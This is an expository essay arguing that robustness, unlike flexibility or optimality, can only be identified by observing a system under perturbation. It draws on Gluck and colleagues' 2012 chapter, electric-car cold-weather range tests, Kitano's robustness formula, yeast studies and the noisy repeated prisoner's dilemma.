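# Robustness, optimality and flexibility: why robustness can only be identified under perturbation

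## The claim and the terms it uses

Robustness is the extent to which a system keeps doing its job when conditions change. It matters in engineering, biology and the design of decision rules. People often confuse it with optimality and flexibility. A system is optimal if no available alternative does better by some stated criterion, and flexible if it can change how it acts to suit its conditions. Gluck, McNamara and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness in a Variable Environment*, argued that the three properties also require different evidence to identify. Observing a system in unchanging conditions may show that it is flexible, or even optimal, but reveals nothing about its robustness.

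Suppose two car engines run equally well on a mild day, but only one of them starts in January. A buyer who tried them only in May could not have told from those trials which one it would be.

Electric cars are a real example. *How WLTP EV Range Is Calculated* (2026) explains that the official range of a car sold in Europe comes from a laboratory test at 23 °C. In that test, the MG S6 and the Opel Grandland have almost the same range, at 485 and 484 kilometres. In January 2026 the Norwegian Automobile Federation drove 24 new models across snow and mountain passes, in temperatures that fell to about −31 °C. The MG covered 345 kilometres and the Opel 262, according to Dnistran (2026), in *25 EVs Were Range-Tested In Extreme Cold. It Didn’t Go Well*. Nobody could have predicted this gap of 83 kilometres from the official figures, though it is not purely an effect of temperature, because the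 drive also involved hills and traffic, and the organisers pulled some cars off the road early for safety.

Rankings can also reverse. When the same organisers repeated the test in summer, at 12 to 18 °C, the MG S6 went 502 kilometres and the MG IM6 went 446, according to Carscoops' *BMW Beat 23 Other EVs In Range, Then Beat Its Own Too* (2026). In the winter test, the IM6 had gone further, 352 kilometres to 345. Seven kilometres is a small margin for a road test, but the S6 certainly did not have its 56-kilometre summer lead in winter. The EU now requires a second range test, at −7 °C, for new types of electric car on its standard approval route, with effect from 29 November 2026.

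### Where the claim comes from

The 2012 chapter grew out of an Ernst Strüngmann Forum held in Frankfurt in June 2011. Peter Hammerstein, a theoretical biologist, and Jeffrey Stevens, who studies animal decision making, chaired it. In their programme, *Evolving the Mechanisms of Decision Making*, they set out to develop an alternative to the decision theory that starts from axioms about rational preference. Under the standard theory, which goes back to Pascal and Fermat in 1654, an agent should weight the value of each outcome by its probability and take the option with the highest total. Hammerstein and Stevens complained that humans and other animals systematically violate the theory's predictions, and that economists and psychologists had responded by patching it. The organisers wanted to start again from natural selection and the cognitive mechanisms it has produced.

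One of the four working groups studied robustness, and its questions included how robustness relates to flexibility. Hammerstein and Stevens collected the results in *Evolution and the Mechanisms of Decision Making*, published by MIT Press. The robustness chapter has eleven authors, including the cognitive scientist Kevin Gluck, the mathematician John McNamara, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, the game theorist and Nobel laureate Reinhard Selten, and the philosopher of science William Wimsatt.

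The chapter's main thesis is that the need for robustness has been a key driver in the evolution of different decision-making mechanisms. It opens with tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying whatever one's partner did last. Tit-for-tat can sustain a truce between trenches, but one accidental shot can set off a spiral of retaliation, so a strategy that works without mistakes may fail once they occur. The claim about evidence takes up only a few sentences, in a passage meant to distinguish robustness from related concepts, and has three parts.

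- Robustness is "only identifiable within the context of environmental variation and perturbation". To demonstrate it, someone has to assess how well the system functions across changes in its conditions.
- Flexibility and optimality can be demonstrable in a static environment. The wording is cautious. Gluck and colleagues write that this "may be possible", and for optimality they ask that the environment be certain as well as static. Any such result holds only within the fixed dimensions that define the operating environment.
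- Robustness separates clearly from flexibility and from a local notion of optimality. It separates less easily from what Gluck and colleagues call a more holistic notion of optimality, because one can always build robustness into the latter.

The chapter also states that robustness is "irrelevant" if everything about a system's environment is static. This concerns whether robustness matters for the system, whereas identifiability concerns what an observer can find out. For example, an engine that never leaves a heated garage may have a serious weakness in the cold. The weakness does no harm in the garage and, separately, an observer could not detect it there.

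### The terms

The function of a system is what the system is there to do, or the level at which it does it. Gluck and colleagues deliberately use the word broadly to cover a purpose, a process or an outcome. A performance criterion is a rule for scoring how well the system carries out its function, and one function can have several criteria. In the Norwegian winter test, the Lucid Air drove further than any other car, about 520 kilometres, but it also lost 46% of its official range, tying with the Opel for the largest loss. Its ranking therefore depends on whether the criterion is distance or distance relative to the official range.

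A perturbation is a change, outside or inside the system, that could affect its function. Flack, Hammerstein and Krakauer (2011), in *Robustness in Biological and Social Systems*, a draft for the same volume, contrast a paper aeroplane thrown at someone from four feet with a large rock thrown from the same distance. Surviving the paper aeroplane is not evidence of robustness, because it could not have affected the person's function. Their second example combines an inner and an outer perturbation. Two women appear healthy, but one has a damaged tumour-suppressor gene, which would normally stop abnormal cells from multiplying. When both women are exposed to ultraviolet radiation, only she develops a melanoma.

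A static environment is one whose relevant conditions do not vary while someone observes the system. An environment can be static in one respect and not in another. In the European range test, for example, the air in the test cell stays within a small tolerance of 23 °C, while the car's speed changes second by second and briefly reaches 131 kilometres an hour.

A policy is the rule or setting by which a system acts, and it may stay fixed or change with conditions. Gluck and colleagues start from the performance curve, which plots a system's performance against the state of its environment. A car engine performs worse at very low and very high temperatures, and different engines have differently shaped curves. They give the example of the original air-cooled Volkswagen engine, which started more reliably in the cold than its water-cooled competitors. Even two points on such a curve are informative.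 According to the US government's *Fuel Economy in Cold Weather*, a petrol car's mileage in city driving is roughly 15% lower at −7 °C than at 25 °C, while an electric car's range in mixed driving can fall by 41%.

Robustness is the extent to which a system keeps its function under a stated set of perturbations. It comes in degrees, and a system can be robust to one kind of change and fragile under another. The set needs to be stated because the degree of robustness depends on it. "Robust to winter", for example, is too vague to score. The FIA's *How do EVs Perform at -32°C?* (2026) reports that the electric cars in the 2026 winter test lost 38% of their official range on average. In the milder winter test a year earlier, the average loss was about 18%, according to newmobility.news' *Lucid Air wins winter test, but suffers greatest battery drop* (2026). The two tests used different line-ups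 of cars, but much of the difference presumably comes from the weather.

Optimality can be local or across environments. A system is locally optimal if it performs at least as well as every available alternative in one fixed environment. It is optimal across environments if it scores best on a criterion that combines performance over many environments, such as an average weighted by how often each occurs. The 2012 chapter calls this holistic optimality. Both kinds depend on which alternatives are available, so a system can stop being optimal without changing if someone builds a better one. Flexibility is the capacity to change policy to suit current conditions. It is a property of how a system acts, whereas robustness is a property of the results it produces.

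The last term, "identifiable", is a technical term from statistics and econometrics. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, credit it to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 wanted to separate two reasons why a question can't be answered from data. One is that there are too few data, which can be fixed by collecting more. The other, which is the concern of identification, is that the question couldn't be answered from that kind of data "even from an infinite number of observations".

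Let λ(*S*) be what an observer would see of a system *S*, and θ(*S*) the property of interest, where *S* can be any system the observer might be facing. Their definition, slightly simplified, is that θ is identifiable at an observation ℓ if every system with λ(*S*) = ℓ has the same value of θ(*S*). Otherwise, at least two systems that differ in θ would produce ℓ, and repeating the observation would not distinguish them. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) makes the same point about measurement schedules, where no amount of further sampling under the same protocol can tell such cases apart, though a different protocol might.

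### Four systems in three temperatures

An invented example illustrates the terms. Four engines run in cold, mild and hot weather, and each gets a score out of ten on a single performance criterion.

| System | Cold | Mild | Hot | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 2 | fixed |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | fixed |
| C | 8 | 10 | 8 | fixed |
| D | 9 | 9 | 9 | adjusts to the weather, at a cost of 1 |

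The sensors and controls that let D adjust lower its score from 10 to 9 in all weathers, including the mild weather in which A and C do perfectly well without them.

Someone who sees the engines only in mild weather can't tell A and C apart, since both score 10. D scores slightly lower, and B scores lowest. The other two columns show that A loses eight points whenever the weather is outside the mild range, C loses two, and B and D lose nothing.

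Among the four engines, A and C are both locally optimal in mild weather, and D is locally optimal in cold or hot weather. If the three kinds of weather are equally common and the engines are judged by average score, D is also optimal across environments, with 9 against about 8.7 for C, 7 for B and 4.7 for A. Only D is flexible. B's performance curve is as flat as D's, even though B does the same thing in all weather and D constantly adjusts.

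B's performance doesn't change with temperature, but C scores higher than B at every temperature. Which of them counts as more robust depends on whether robustness is measured by how steady performance is or by how high it is.

### The forager in the 2012 chapter

Gluck and colleagues illustrate their distinctions with a figure of a hypothetical example, which they call intentionally abstract. An animal or machine forages in an environment whose state is a single number *e* between 0 and 10, which might stand for the rate at which prey arrive. Its policy is also a number, *p*, between 0 and 10, which might stand for how strongly it prefers exploiting known food sources to exploring for new ones. Each pair of *e* and *p* yields a level of performance, and the figure plots these levels as a surface, once in three dimensions and once as a contour map. The last panel shows two slices through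 the surface, which are the performance curves of the fixed policies *p* = 4 and *p* = 9.

When *e* is near 2, a forager fixed at *p* = 4 does as well as any forager can, but if *e* drifts to about 3, its performance is "catastrophically bad". The performance of a forager fixed at *p* = 9 varies much less with *e*, but is rather poor at low values of *e* compared with what other policies could achieve there. In the engine example, *p* = 4 resembles A and *p* = 9 resembles B. Neither resembles C, which matches the best in mild weather and still does well in other weather.

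D does have a counterpart. Asterisks on the surface mark the best policy for each state of the environment, and a forager that could measure *e* and reset *p* accordingly could follow them. Gluck and colleagues treat this as a case of flexibility aiding robustness, and they list its drawbacks. The forager has to sample the environment to learn *e*, and may be acting on a bad policy in the meantime. Its estimate may be wrong by chance, and it needs extra machinery to measure and adjust.

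The surface also has a region, with *e* near 10, where every value of *p* does about equally well. A forager there is robust to internal perturbation, because damage or decay could shift its policy and barely change its performance. Human engineers might have prepared for a jump in *e* to 20, outside the plotted range, by extrapolating from a theory, but natural selection responds only to environments that have already occurred.

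Gluck and colleagues call the question of which of the two fixed policies is better "formally unanswerable in any absolute sense", because the answer depends on how often each state of the environment occurs and on what the forager stands to lose. The policy *p* = 9 is safer if a single collapse is fatal and *e* sometimes reaches 3, while *p* = 4 is better if only the average counts and *e* almost always stays near 2.

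## How robustness is defined and measured

A claim that a system is robust is unfinished until it states in what respect, and to what. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, give the example of the question "Are bacteria robust?", which has no answer until someone supplies four things:

- the system, meaning which species, how many cells and in what surroundings
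- the property that measures its performance, such as growth, movement or reproduction
- the set of perturbations, such as changes in temperature, pressure or nutrients
- a measure of how insensitive the property is to those perturbations

The scheme comes from work by David Alderson and John Doyle, who required the property to be invariant. Schwarze and colleagues relaxed this to "insensitive", because hardly any property of a real system stays exactly the same under perturbation.

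Studies can seem to contradict each other when they differ in these specifications. Ecologists who studied food webs, where one species eats another, found that densely connected webs were more robust to the loss of species. Others studied networks of species that benefit each other and found that dense connections made them less robust. Schwarze and colleagues treat these results as answers to different questions, so both can be right, and neither shows that dense networks in general are robust or fragile.

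An airliner with electronic flight controls is neither simply robust nor simply fragile. It withstands most component failures and most turbulence, but a total loss of electrical power, although very unlikely, would make it uncontrollable. The Wright brothers' Flyer was far more delicate, but its flight controls did not depend on electricity.

Psychologists have had the same problem with the word "robustness". In a debate about how to make models of the mind more robust, Vandekerckhove (2019) agreed with Gluck that robustness implies both a function and a perturbation.

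Lesne (2008), in *Robustness*, adds two more requirements, a tolerance for how much the feature may change and still count as preserved, and a time scale for how long it has to last. Her account of how bacteria find food shows why the time scale matters. A bacterium detects so few nutrient molecules at a time that it can't reliably tell which side has more of them. It therefore alternates between swimming in a straight line and tumbling on the spot, then setting off in a random direction. When it detects more nutrients, it swims for longer before the next tumble. Any one swim may go the wrong way, but over many swims the bacterium moves towards the food, so its direction is robust to molecular noise only over the longer time scale.

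The tolerance can also depend on the size of the perturbation. The European structural codes that Gluck and colleagues quote require that an explosion, an impact or a human error not damage a building "to an extent disproportionate to the original cause". Under this rule, a gas explosion in one flat may wreck that flat but should not bring down the whole tower.

### Keeping a function without keeping a state

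The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano defined robustness as a property that lets a system maintain its functions against internal and external perturbations. *Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems* (Češka, Šafránek and colleagues, 2014) starts from this definition. The word "functions" is important because several related concepts are about states instead.

Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps an organism's internal state roughly constant, as when a person's temperature stays near 37 °C. In the mathematics of systems that change over time, stability usually means that a system returns to its earlier state after a small displacement. A robust system need not keep its state constant or return to an earlier one. When a tardigrade, a microscopic animal, dries out, it produces large amounts of the sugar trehalose and almost completely shuts down its metabolism. Although hardly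 anything about its internal state stays constant, it can survive like this for years and become active again when water returns.

Instability can even make a system more robust. HIV mutates quickly, which makes it robust to many drugs because some variants escape each treatment. Robustness and homeostasis coincide only when the system's function is to maintain a state, as with a thermostat.

The tardigrade also shows that whether an organism counts as robust can depend on which function we choose. A tardigrade survives drying out, but it stops feeding and reproducing completely until it recovers. It is therefore robust to drying if its function is to survive, but not if its function is to feed or reproduce.

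Krakauer's *Robustness in Biological Systems* describes two ways in which an organism can keep a function under perturbation. Its observable traits can resist the perturbation, or they can track it by changing as conditions change. Healing can also restore function without restoring the original state, since a healed limb may work again but have a different form. In the engine example, B resists the weather and D tracks it.

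### Robustness and recovery

Many researchers use "resilience" for the ability to recover after a perturbation has changed the system. Schwarze and colleagues illustrate the difference with graphs of performance over time. Robustness can be measured, for example, by how little performance drops when the perturbation strikes, and resilience by how quickly performance returns to its original level. In this usage, a power grid is robust if it rarely has blackouts and resilient if it restores power quickly after one.

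A system can be robust without being resilient, and vice versa. A plant that grows under many constant levels of light but can't cope when the light keeps changing is robust but not resilient. Another plant is resilient but not robust if it makes up for dark periods by growing fast in the sun but can't grow in permanent shade.

How an observer takes measurements can hide this difference. Suppose an inspector checks a power grid at eight each morning and almost always finds it working. The grid may rarely fail, or it may fail many times a day for a few seconds at a time. The inspector's records would look the same in both cases, however many mornings they covered.

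Lesne argues that the distinction between resilience and robustness is in practice "not so deep". In her example, a new species enters an ecosystem and multiplies, and some native species seem to disappear. A few generations later, the newcomer has settled in and the original ecosystem is almost restored. An ecologist who watched year by year would call this resilience. One who compared the ecosystem before and long after, and accepted small differences, might call it robustness. Her argument seems right as long as the system survives the temporary decline. A bird that has to eat every day can starve in the first week even if the month's average food supply is adequate.

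### Perturbations inside and outside the system

Whether a perturbation comes from inside or outside a system is not always obvious. Gluck and colleagues ask whether an animal's hormones and energy reserves belong to the organism or to its environment, since its decision mechanisms have to work within the body. They note that internal and external changes can require different protection because they occur over different time scales. An animal that regulates its temperature, for example, has to cope with both kinds of change.

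Krakauer gives another reason to separate genetic from environmental perturbations in biology, which is that offspring inherit only the genetic ones. A mutation that does little harm can therefore persist for generations, while each generation encounters environmental perturbations anew.

Lesne distinguishes internal perturbations that change a system's parameters from those that change its constitution, such as the loss of an organ or the arrival of a new species. Parameter changes are much easier to study because a researcher can plot performance against a parameter's value, whereas the removal of different organs can't be placed on a scale. In psychology, *On Robustness* (2019) treats the robustness of a decision-making model as insensitivity to errors in the model's own parameters.

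Schwarze and colleagues reserve "robustness" for a comparison between a system before and after a perturbation, which requires choosing a starting state. They use "persistence" for insensitivity to uncertain parameters, which researchers can assess by comparing performance over a range of possible values. A model can therefore produce the same prediction for every plausible parameter value without anyone having shown what happens when the real parameter changes.

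Lesne also distinguishes temporary from permanent perturbations, and fast from slow ones. Very fast changes may average out before a system responds, and very slow ones may give it time to adjust. Citing Erica Jen, she adds that researchers should consider targeted perturbations and combinations of them, because a system that copes with a wide range of conditions may still break down under one particular sequence.

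### Kitano's measure

In 2007 Kitano turned his definition into a formula. Bianconi, Baldelli and colleagues (2015), in *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks*, write it as an integral. With slightly simpler symbols, it is

*R* = ∫ ψ(*p*) *D*(*p*) d*p*

Here *p* is a perturbation, ψ(*p*) is its probability, and the integral runs over the stated set of perturbations. If the set is a list of separate perturbations, a sum replaces the integral. *D*(*p*) measures how much of its function the system retains, as performance under the perturbation divided by performance in the unperturbed state. If performance falls below a stated minimum, *D*(*p*) is zero. For example, if a perturbation reduces a cell's production of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, by 20% and production still meets the minimum, *D*(*p*) is 0.8.

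Češka and colleagues explain that the result is a weighted average of how well the system maintains its function. The formula does not specify the function, the perturbations or the minimum, so two researchers can apply it to the same system and get different scores.

For the four engines, let mild weather be the unperturbed state, let cold and hot weather be equally likely, and set no minimum for now. Engine A falls from 10 to 2 in both cold and hot weather, so it retains a fifth of its function and scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. B stays at 7 and scores 1.0. C falls from 10 to 8 and scores 0.8, and D scores 1.0.

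So Kitano's measure ranks B above C, even though C runs better than B in every kind of weather. C scores lower because its performance drops two points from its excellent level in mild weather, while B starts from a lower level and has no comparable drop.

The same thing happens with real cars. If *D* is the share of a car's official range that it keeps in the Norwegian winter test, the Lucid Air and the Opel Grandland both score 0.54, although the Lucid drove almost twice as far.

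The score also depends on which state is treated as unperturbed. For engines used in the Arctic, it might be more natural to treat cold weather as normal and mild and hot weather as the perturbations. A then improves from 2 to 10 in mild weather and stays at 2 in hot weather, which gives it a score of 3.0. C scores about 1.1, and B and D still score 1.0. A is now rated the most robust, even though it barely runs in the cold. Capping *D* at 1, so that improvements earn no extra credit, would remove this absurd result, but it would also give all four engines the same score of 1.0.

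For this reason, *Robustness quantification of a mutant library screen revealed key genetic markers* (2024), a study of yeast, advises against measuring robustness relative to a control condition. Unlike an electric car, which has an official test temperature, yeast may grow in many mixtures, none of which is obviously the normal one.

Both groups of systems biologists used Kitano's formula on models of cells. Bianconi and colleagues applied it to a signalling network in lung cancer, where the aim is to make the system less robust, since robustness is desirable only if one wants the system to keep doing what it does. They looked for a few components that a drug could hold at chosen levels to bring the cancer cells' tendency to multiply closer to that of normal cells.

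Češka and colleagues adapted the formula to cells in which only a few molecules take part in a reaction. Chance then matters, so the same cell can behave differently each time it undergoes the same perturbation. They therefore express the function as a precise statement, for example that a signalling protein remains at a high concentration for the first ten minutes, and calculate the probability that it is true. Their method also gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the result across the whole range of perturbations. This is slower than testing a sample of points, but a sample can miss a sudden drop between points, like the forager's collapse when *e* reaches 3.

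Reporting the full curve as well as the final score is important because an average can hide a rare disaster. Lesne looks at the whole distribution of outcomes. She counts a system as robust if nearly all outcomes lie close to its unperturbed behaviour, and as non-robust if extreme departures have more than a negligible probability.

### Other ways to score the same systems

Gluck and colleagues mention three ways to summarise a performance curve: its mean, its standard deviation and the area beneath it. They don't choose one, and their text supports two different ideas of robustness. They define the term by writing that "greater performance across the environmental dimension equates to greater robustness", which would rank C above B. But when they discuss the forager, they describe low variability as one popular measure of robustness, which would reverse that order.

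The table compares several measures and adds an engine E, which scores 1 out of 10 in all weathers. The three kinds of weather are equally likely, except in the row for Kitano's measure, which leaves out the unperturbed state.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitano's measure, from mild weather, with no minimum | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation (lower is steadier) | 3.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
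| Mean performance | 4.7 | 7 | 8.7 | 9 | 1 |
| Worst case | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Share of weathers with a score of at least 5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of weathers with a score of at least 8.5 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

Mean performance favours engines that run well in common conditions, and lets a very good result in one kind of weather make up for a poor one in another. It is suitable if the owner cares about the total work done over a year, but would be a bad way to choose a lifeboat engine, which has to run in the worst weather.

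A worst-case measure counts only the loss under the least favourable condition. It needs no probabilities, which is useful when they are unknown, but it depends heavily on which conditions are in the set. Adding a single extreme condition can reverse the ranking, however rarely that condition occurs. A very rare condition would barely affect the mean loss unless the loss under it were enormous.

A pass threshold favours engines that are good enough most often, and scoring above the threshold earns nothing extra. Schwarze and colleagues associate this kind of measure with reliability, which is usually the probability that a system meets a stated minimum. It suits the bird that needs a certain amount of food each day. The results depend on where the threshold is set. At 5, engines B, C and D pass in every kind of weather. At 8.5, C does no better than A, although C falls short by only half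 a point in cold and hot weather and A falls short by six and a half.

These are only a few of the possibilities. *Robustness Metrics: Consolidating the Multiple Approaches to Quantify Robustness* (2016), a review of engineering design, found 38 conceptually distinct measures in 108 publications. It sorts them into four classes:

- how sensitive performance is to a change
- how large a range of designs works acceptably
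- the expected level and spread of performance
- the probability of meeting a requirement

The choice of robustness measure affects practical decisions. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018), an article on planning under deep uncertainty, cites recent studies in which different measures ranked the same options differently.

Malak, Baxter and Hsiao (2015), in *A Decision-based Perspective on Assessing System Robustness*, argue that the main use of a robustness measure is to help someone choose a design, so it should agree with decision theory. They find that existing measures do not, including those that use the standard deviation or, like Kitano's, the expected ratio of perturbed to normal performance. For example, a buyer who wants the highest possible performance has no reason to choose engine B over engine C in any weather, but B scores better on both kinds of measure.

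People sometimes want steadiness for its own sake, and the performance criterion should then reflect that. A machine may need a motor that runs at the same speed all day, for instance, because a faster one would damage it. The scores in the example would be wrong for such a case. If the ideal output is 7, an output of 10 is an error and should score lower. B would then beat C on mean performance as well as steadiness, so the two measures would no longer conflict. Measures of steadiness are most misleading when higher performance really is better.

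### Is a system that always performs badly robust?

Engine E barely runs, so it seems odd to call it robust, but it gets the highest possible score for steadiness and on Kitano's measure without a minimum. Gluck and colleagues write that robustness is "only present when the system's function is preserved". This doesn't necessarily rule E out, because they also allow "function" to mean a level of performance, and E preserves its level perfectly.

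The requirement excludes E only if "function" means doing the engine's intended job to a minimum standard. Kitano's formula allows for such a standard, because the term *D* is zero whenever the system fails to meet it. With a minimum of 5, engines A and E score 0, while engines B, C and D keep their scores. The minimum has to be absolute, because if it were half of each engine's own performance in mild weather, E would pass and keep its score of 1.

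Kitano's ratio is undefined for an engine that doesn't run at all, because the engine's performance is zero in every condition and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. An absolute minimum also settles this case, because the engine fails in every condition and scores 0.

A minimum standard doesn't remove the conflict between B and C, though. Both meet a standard of 5, and B still scores 1.0 and C 0.8. The simplest remedy is to report the level of performance alongside the robustness score.

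### Measuring decision rules and yeast

Walsh, Einstein and Gluck (2013) wanted to replace vague talk of robustness in cognitive science with a quantitative method. They demonstrated it on heuristics, simple rules for making decisions, because psychologists often describe these as robust. To test such a claim, one has to specify a function, a performance criterion and a perturbation. For example, the function might be to choose the better of two options, the criterion might be the share of correct choices, and the perturbation might be a change in how reliable the available clues are.

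Yeast researchers have gone further towards a routine laboratory test. Factories use yeast to make ethanol from woody plant material, but breaking down the material also produces substances that can harm the yeast. In *Quantification of Microbial Robustness in Yeast* (2022), researchers grew three strains of baker's yeast, one laboratory and two industrial, under 29 conditions, each containing a single component of the broken-down plant material. They measured five functions: the maximum growth rate, the delay before growth, the dry weight of the cells, and the yields of biomass and ethanol.

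The industrial strain Ethanol Red performed better than the other two on every function except ethanol yield. Aldehydes harmed all five functions, whereas pentose sugars left them unchanged or improved them. A perturbation in this experiment is therefore a different condition, which may be favourable.

The robustness score uses the Fano factor, which is the variance of the results divided by their mean. The formula removes the units and adds a minus sign, so a perfectly steady strain scores zero and less steady strains have negative scores. The score requires no control condition, so there is no need to choose an unperturbed state. For the engines, the Fano factor before any rescaling is about 3.0 for A, 0.1 for C and zero for B and D. B therefore still scores better than C, and a strain that grew equally poorly in every condition would get the best possible score.

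*Four ways of implementing robustness quantification in strain characterisation* (2023) stresses that the score is relative, so it is useful for comparing strains or functions but is not an absolute grade. It also plots robustness against performance for five functions, so readers can spot a strain whose performance is steady but poor. Trivellin, Rugbjerg and Olsson (2023) examined both in *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* and found trade-offs between them.

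Researchers have since used the score for perturbations that end before the measurement begins. *Effect of the biomass production conditions on survival of the probiotic yeast* (2026) describes tests of several strains of *S. boulardii*, a yeast that people take for their digestion. To see how much production conditions affected later results, the researchers produced the yeast under a wide variety of conditions, then cultivated it at a few levels of acidity. The scores for the highest level that each culture reached were close to zero for all strains at pH 6.5 and pH 7.7, which means the strains were very robust, but much more negative at pH 7.0.

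## Why one fixed environment cannot reveal robustness

The measures of robustness described so far all need results from more than one condition. Spelled out, the argument that Gluck and colleagues made about static environments has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system's robustness is a summary of its performance curve over a stated set of environments.
2. Watching the system in one static environment gives its performance at one point on that curve.
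3. Two systems can perform equally well at that point and differently everywhere else.
4. Therefore, no calculation from those observations alone can give the system's robustness.

Let *f*(*e*) be a system's performance in environment *e*, and let *e*₀ be the environment in which someone observes it. The observer learns *f*(*e*₀), but a robustness score also depends on *f*(*e*) for the other environments in the stated set. If two systems have the same *f*(*e*₀) but different robustness scores, robustness is not identifiable from that observation. For example, engines A and C both score 10 in mild weather but have different robustness scores.

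The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Are the premises true?

Robustness summarises a curve almost by definition. Schwarze and colleagues point out that several common measures, such as the mean impact and the maximum impact, require a set of more than one perturbation. If the set contained only the environment already observed, every system would count as perfectly robust, which would make the term useless.

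Even when robustness comes from a system's structure, it is a fact about how the system would perform under a perturbation. A bridge with spare cables may be robust whether or not anyone ever tests it, but the spare cables make it robust only because it would stay up if one of the others snapped.

The premise about watching is weaker, because an observer may see more than performance. A mechanic who inspects a car on a mild day may find that its battery is too weak for January, and a driver who keeps careful records may learn something from the one cold morning in May. Neither case is a counterexample to the argument, because the mechanic's inspection and the change in temperature both add information to the record of performance in a fixed environment.

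The chapter's wording also leaves a gap. Gluck and colleagues count damage and decay inside a system as perturbations, and both can happen in a static environment. Someone who runs an engine for ten years in a garage at 20 °C can learn how well it copes with a worn bearing, but not how well it copes with the cold. So the claim holds only if the system's own parts also stay the same, or if "robustness" means robustness to changes in the environment.

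Even then, the observations reveal a little. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and cold, mild and hot weather are equally common. Before any trial, an engine's mean score could be anything from 0 to 10. If it scores 10 in mild weather, the mean must be at least 3.3. If it scores 4 instead, its worst score is at most 4, so one mild day is enough to reject an engine that has to score at least 5 in all weathers. A good score that day isn't enough to accept the engine, because it could still score below 5 in cold or hot weather.

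A single trial sometimes gives no information about steadiness. After a score of 10 in mild weather, the standard deviation across the three kinds of weather could still be anything from 0 to about 4.7, the same range as before the trial.

Systems that match in one environment can differ in others, but only if the systems the observer might be facing include ones that do. Heckman (1999) explains in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that when data fit more than one answer, a researcher can either collect a richer kind of data or rule out some of the possible models in advance.

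For example, a buyer might know that all engines from one factory have performance curves of the same known shape, which differ only in height. One score on a mild day would then determine the whole curve, but the buyer must learn the shape from some other source. Heckman stresses that data cannot test an assumption that is only just strong enough to identify the answer, because rival assumptions fit the same data equally well. Suppose an engine scores 10 in mild weather. That score fits both the assumption that temperature makes no difference, which implies a worst score of 10, and the assumption that any engine loses eight points outside mild weather, which implies a worst score of 2.

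Gluck and colleagues note that all mechanisms are equally robust in a completely random environment. If the task is to guess the tosses of a fair coin, every rule for guessing is right half the time in the long run, so an observer knows how well a rule will do without watching it. Most environments have some regularities, which one system may exploit better than another, and experimenters have found real systems that performed equally well in one environment but differently in the next.

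### Unknown, absent or irrelevant

A system in a static environment can still be robust. The chapter defines robustness by what a system "is able to" maintain, and a system can have an ability that it never uses. Gluck and colleagues rely on this when they write that one can explain an animal's poor performance in its present environment by saying that its behaviour provides robustness in other possible environments. The explanation makes sense only if the animal is already robust. It is also easy to abuse, because nobody can check it by watching the animal in its present environment.

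Economists have had a similar dispute about cause and effect. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, separates the task of defining hypothetical outcomes, such as what the same person would earn under two different tax systems, from the task of working out those outcomes from data. The first task requires a theory. Heckman attributes to the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland the view that a causal effect is defined only if someone could perform an experiment to measure it, and he thinks this view confuses the two tasks. Similarly, what an engine in a heated garage would do at −20 °C is well defined, even though the data contain no record from that temperature.

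The chapter also says that robustness is irrelevant if everything is static. That holds only if the environment stays the same for as long as anyone cares about the system, not just while someone is observing it. Gluck and colleagues discuss an environment that is stable except for El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that comes about every five years. A biologist who visits for three ordinary years sees a static environment and can't tell which animals will cope with El Niño, even though robustness to it matters a lot for the animals.

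The benefits of robustness are irrelevant in an environment that never changes, but robustness can still be a disadvantage there. According to the chapter, individuals with robust mechanisms would make up a gradually shrinking share of the population during long stable periods. Engine D loses a point in all weathers because of its sensors and controls, so someone whose engine will never leave the garage has no use for them and a reason to avoid them.

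### Three strategies that look the same

We can calculate exactly how much a static environment hides in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Consider three strategies:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.
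- Win-stay, lose-shift also begins by cooperating here. It repeats its own previous move after a payoff of 5 or 3, and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0.
- Always-cooperate cooperates whatever happens.

If each strategy plays against a copy of itself and nobody makes a mistake, all three pairs cooperate forever and every player earns 3 points a round. Since every move is the same in all three pairs, you couldn't tell which strategy a pair was using, even from a complete record of a million rounds.

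Now suppose that each player occasionally makes the wrong move by accident. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculated the average payoffs in an infinitely long game. Two tit-for-tat players each receive the average of the four payoffs, (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat, and Ann defects by accident. In the next round, Bob copies her defection while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. After that they take turns defecting, so each gets 5 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5.

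This continues until another accident. If the player due to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects instead, both get stuck in mutual defection and earn 1 point a round. The two accidents are equally likely. Once the players are stuck, the next accident starts them taking turns again.

The pair therefore moves between three phases. An accident ends each phase, so all three last equally long on average. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both lead to taking turns, and taking turns leads to each half the time. So the players spend half their rounds taking turns, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Their average payoff is ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25. Rounds in which both players slip at once don't change this average.

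The rate of accidents doesn't matter either, as long as it isn't zero, because rarer accidents only make the phases longer. But if each player slips once in a thousand rounds on average, a match of 100 rounds has an 82% chance of containing no accident. A tester could therefore choose the right perturbation and still see nothing wrong with tit-for-tat because the match was too short.

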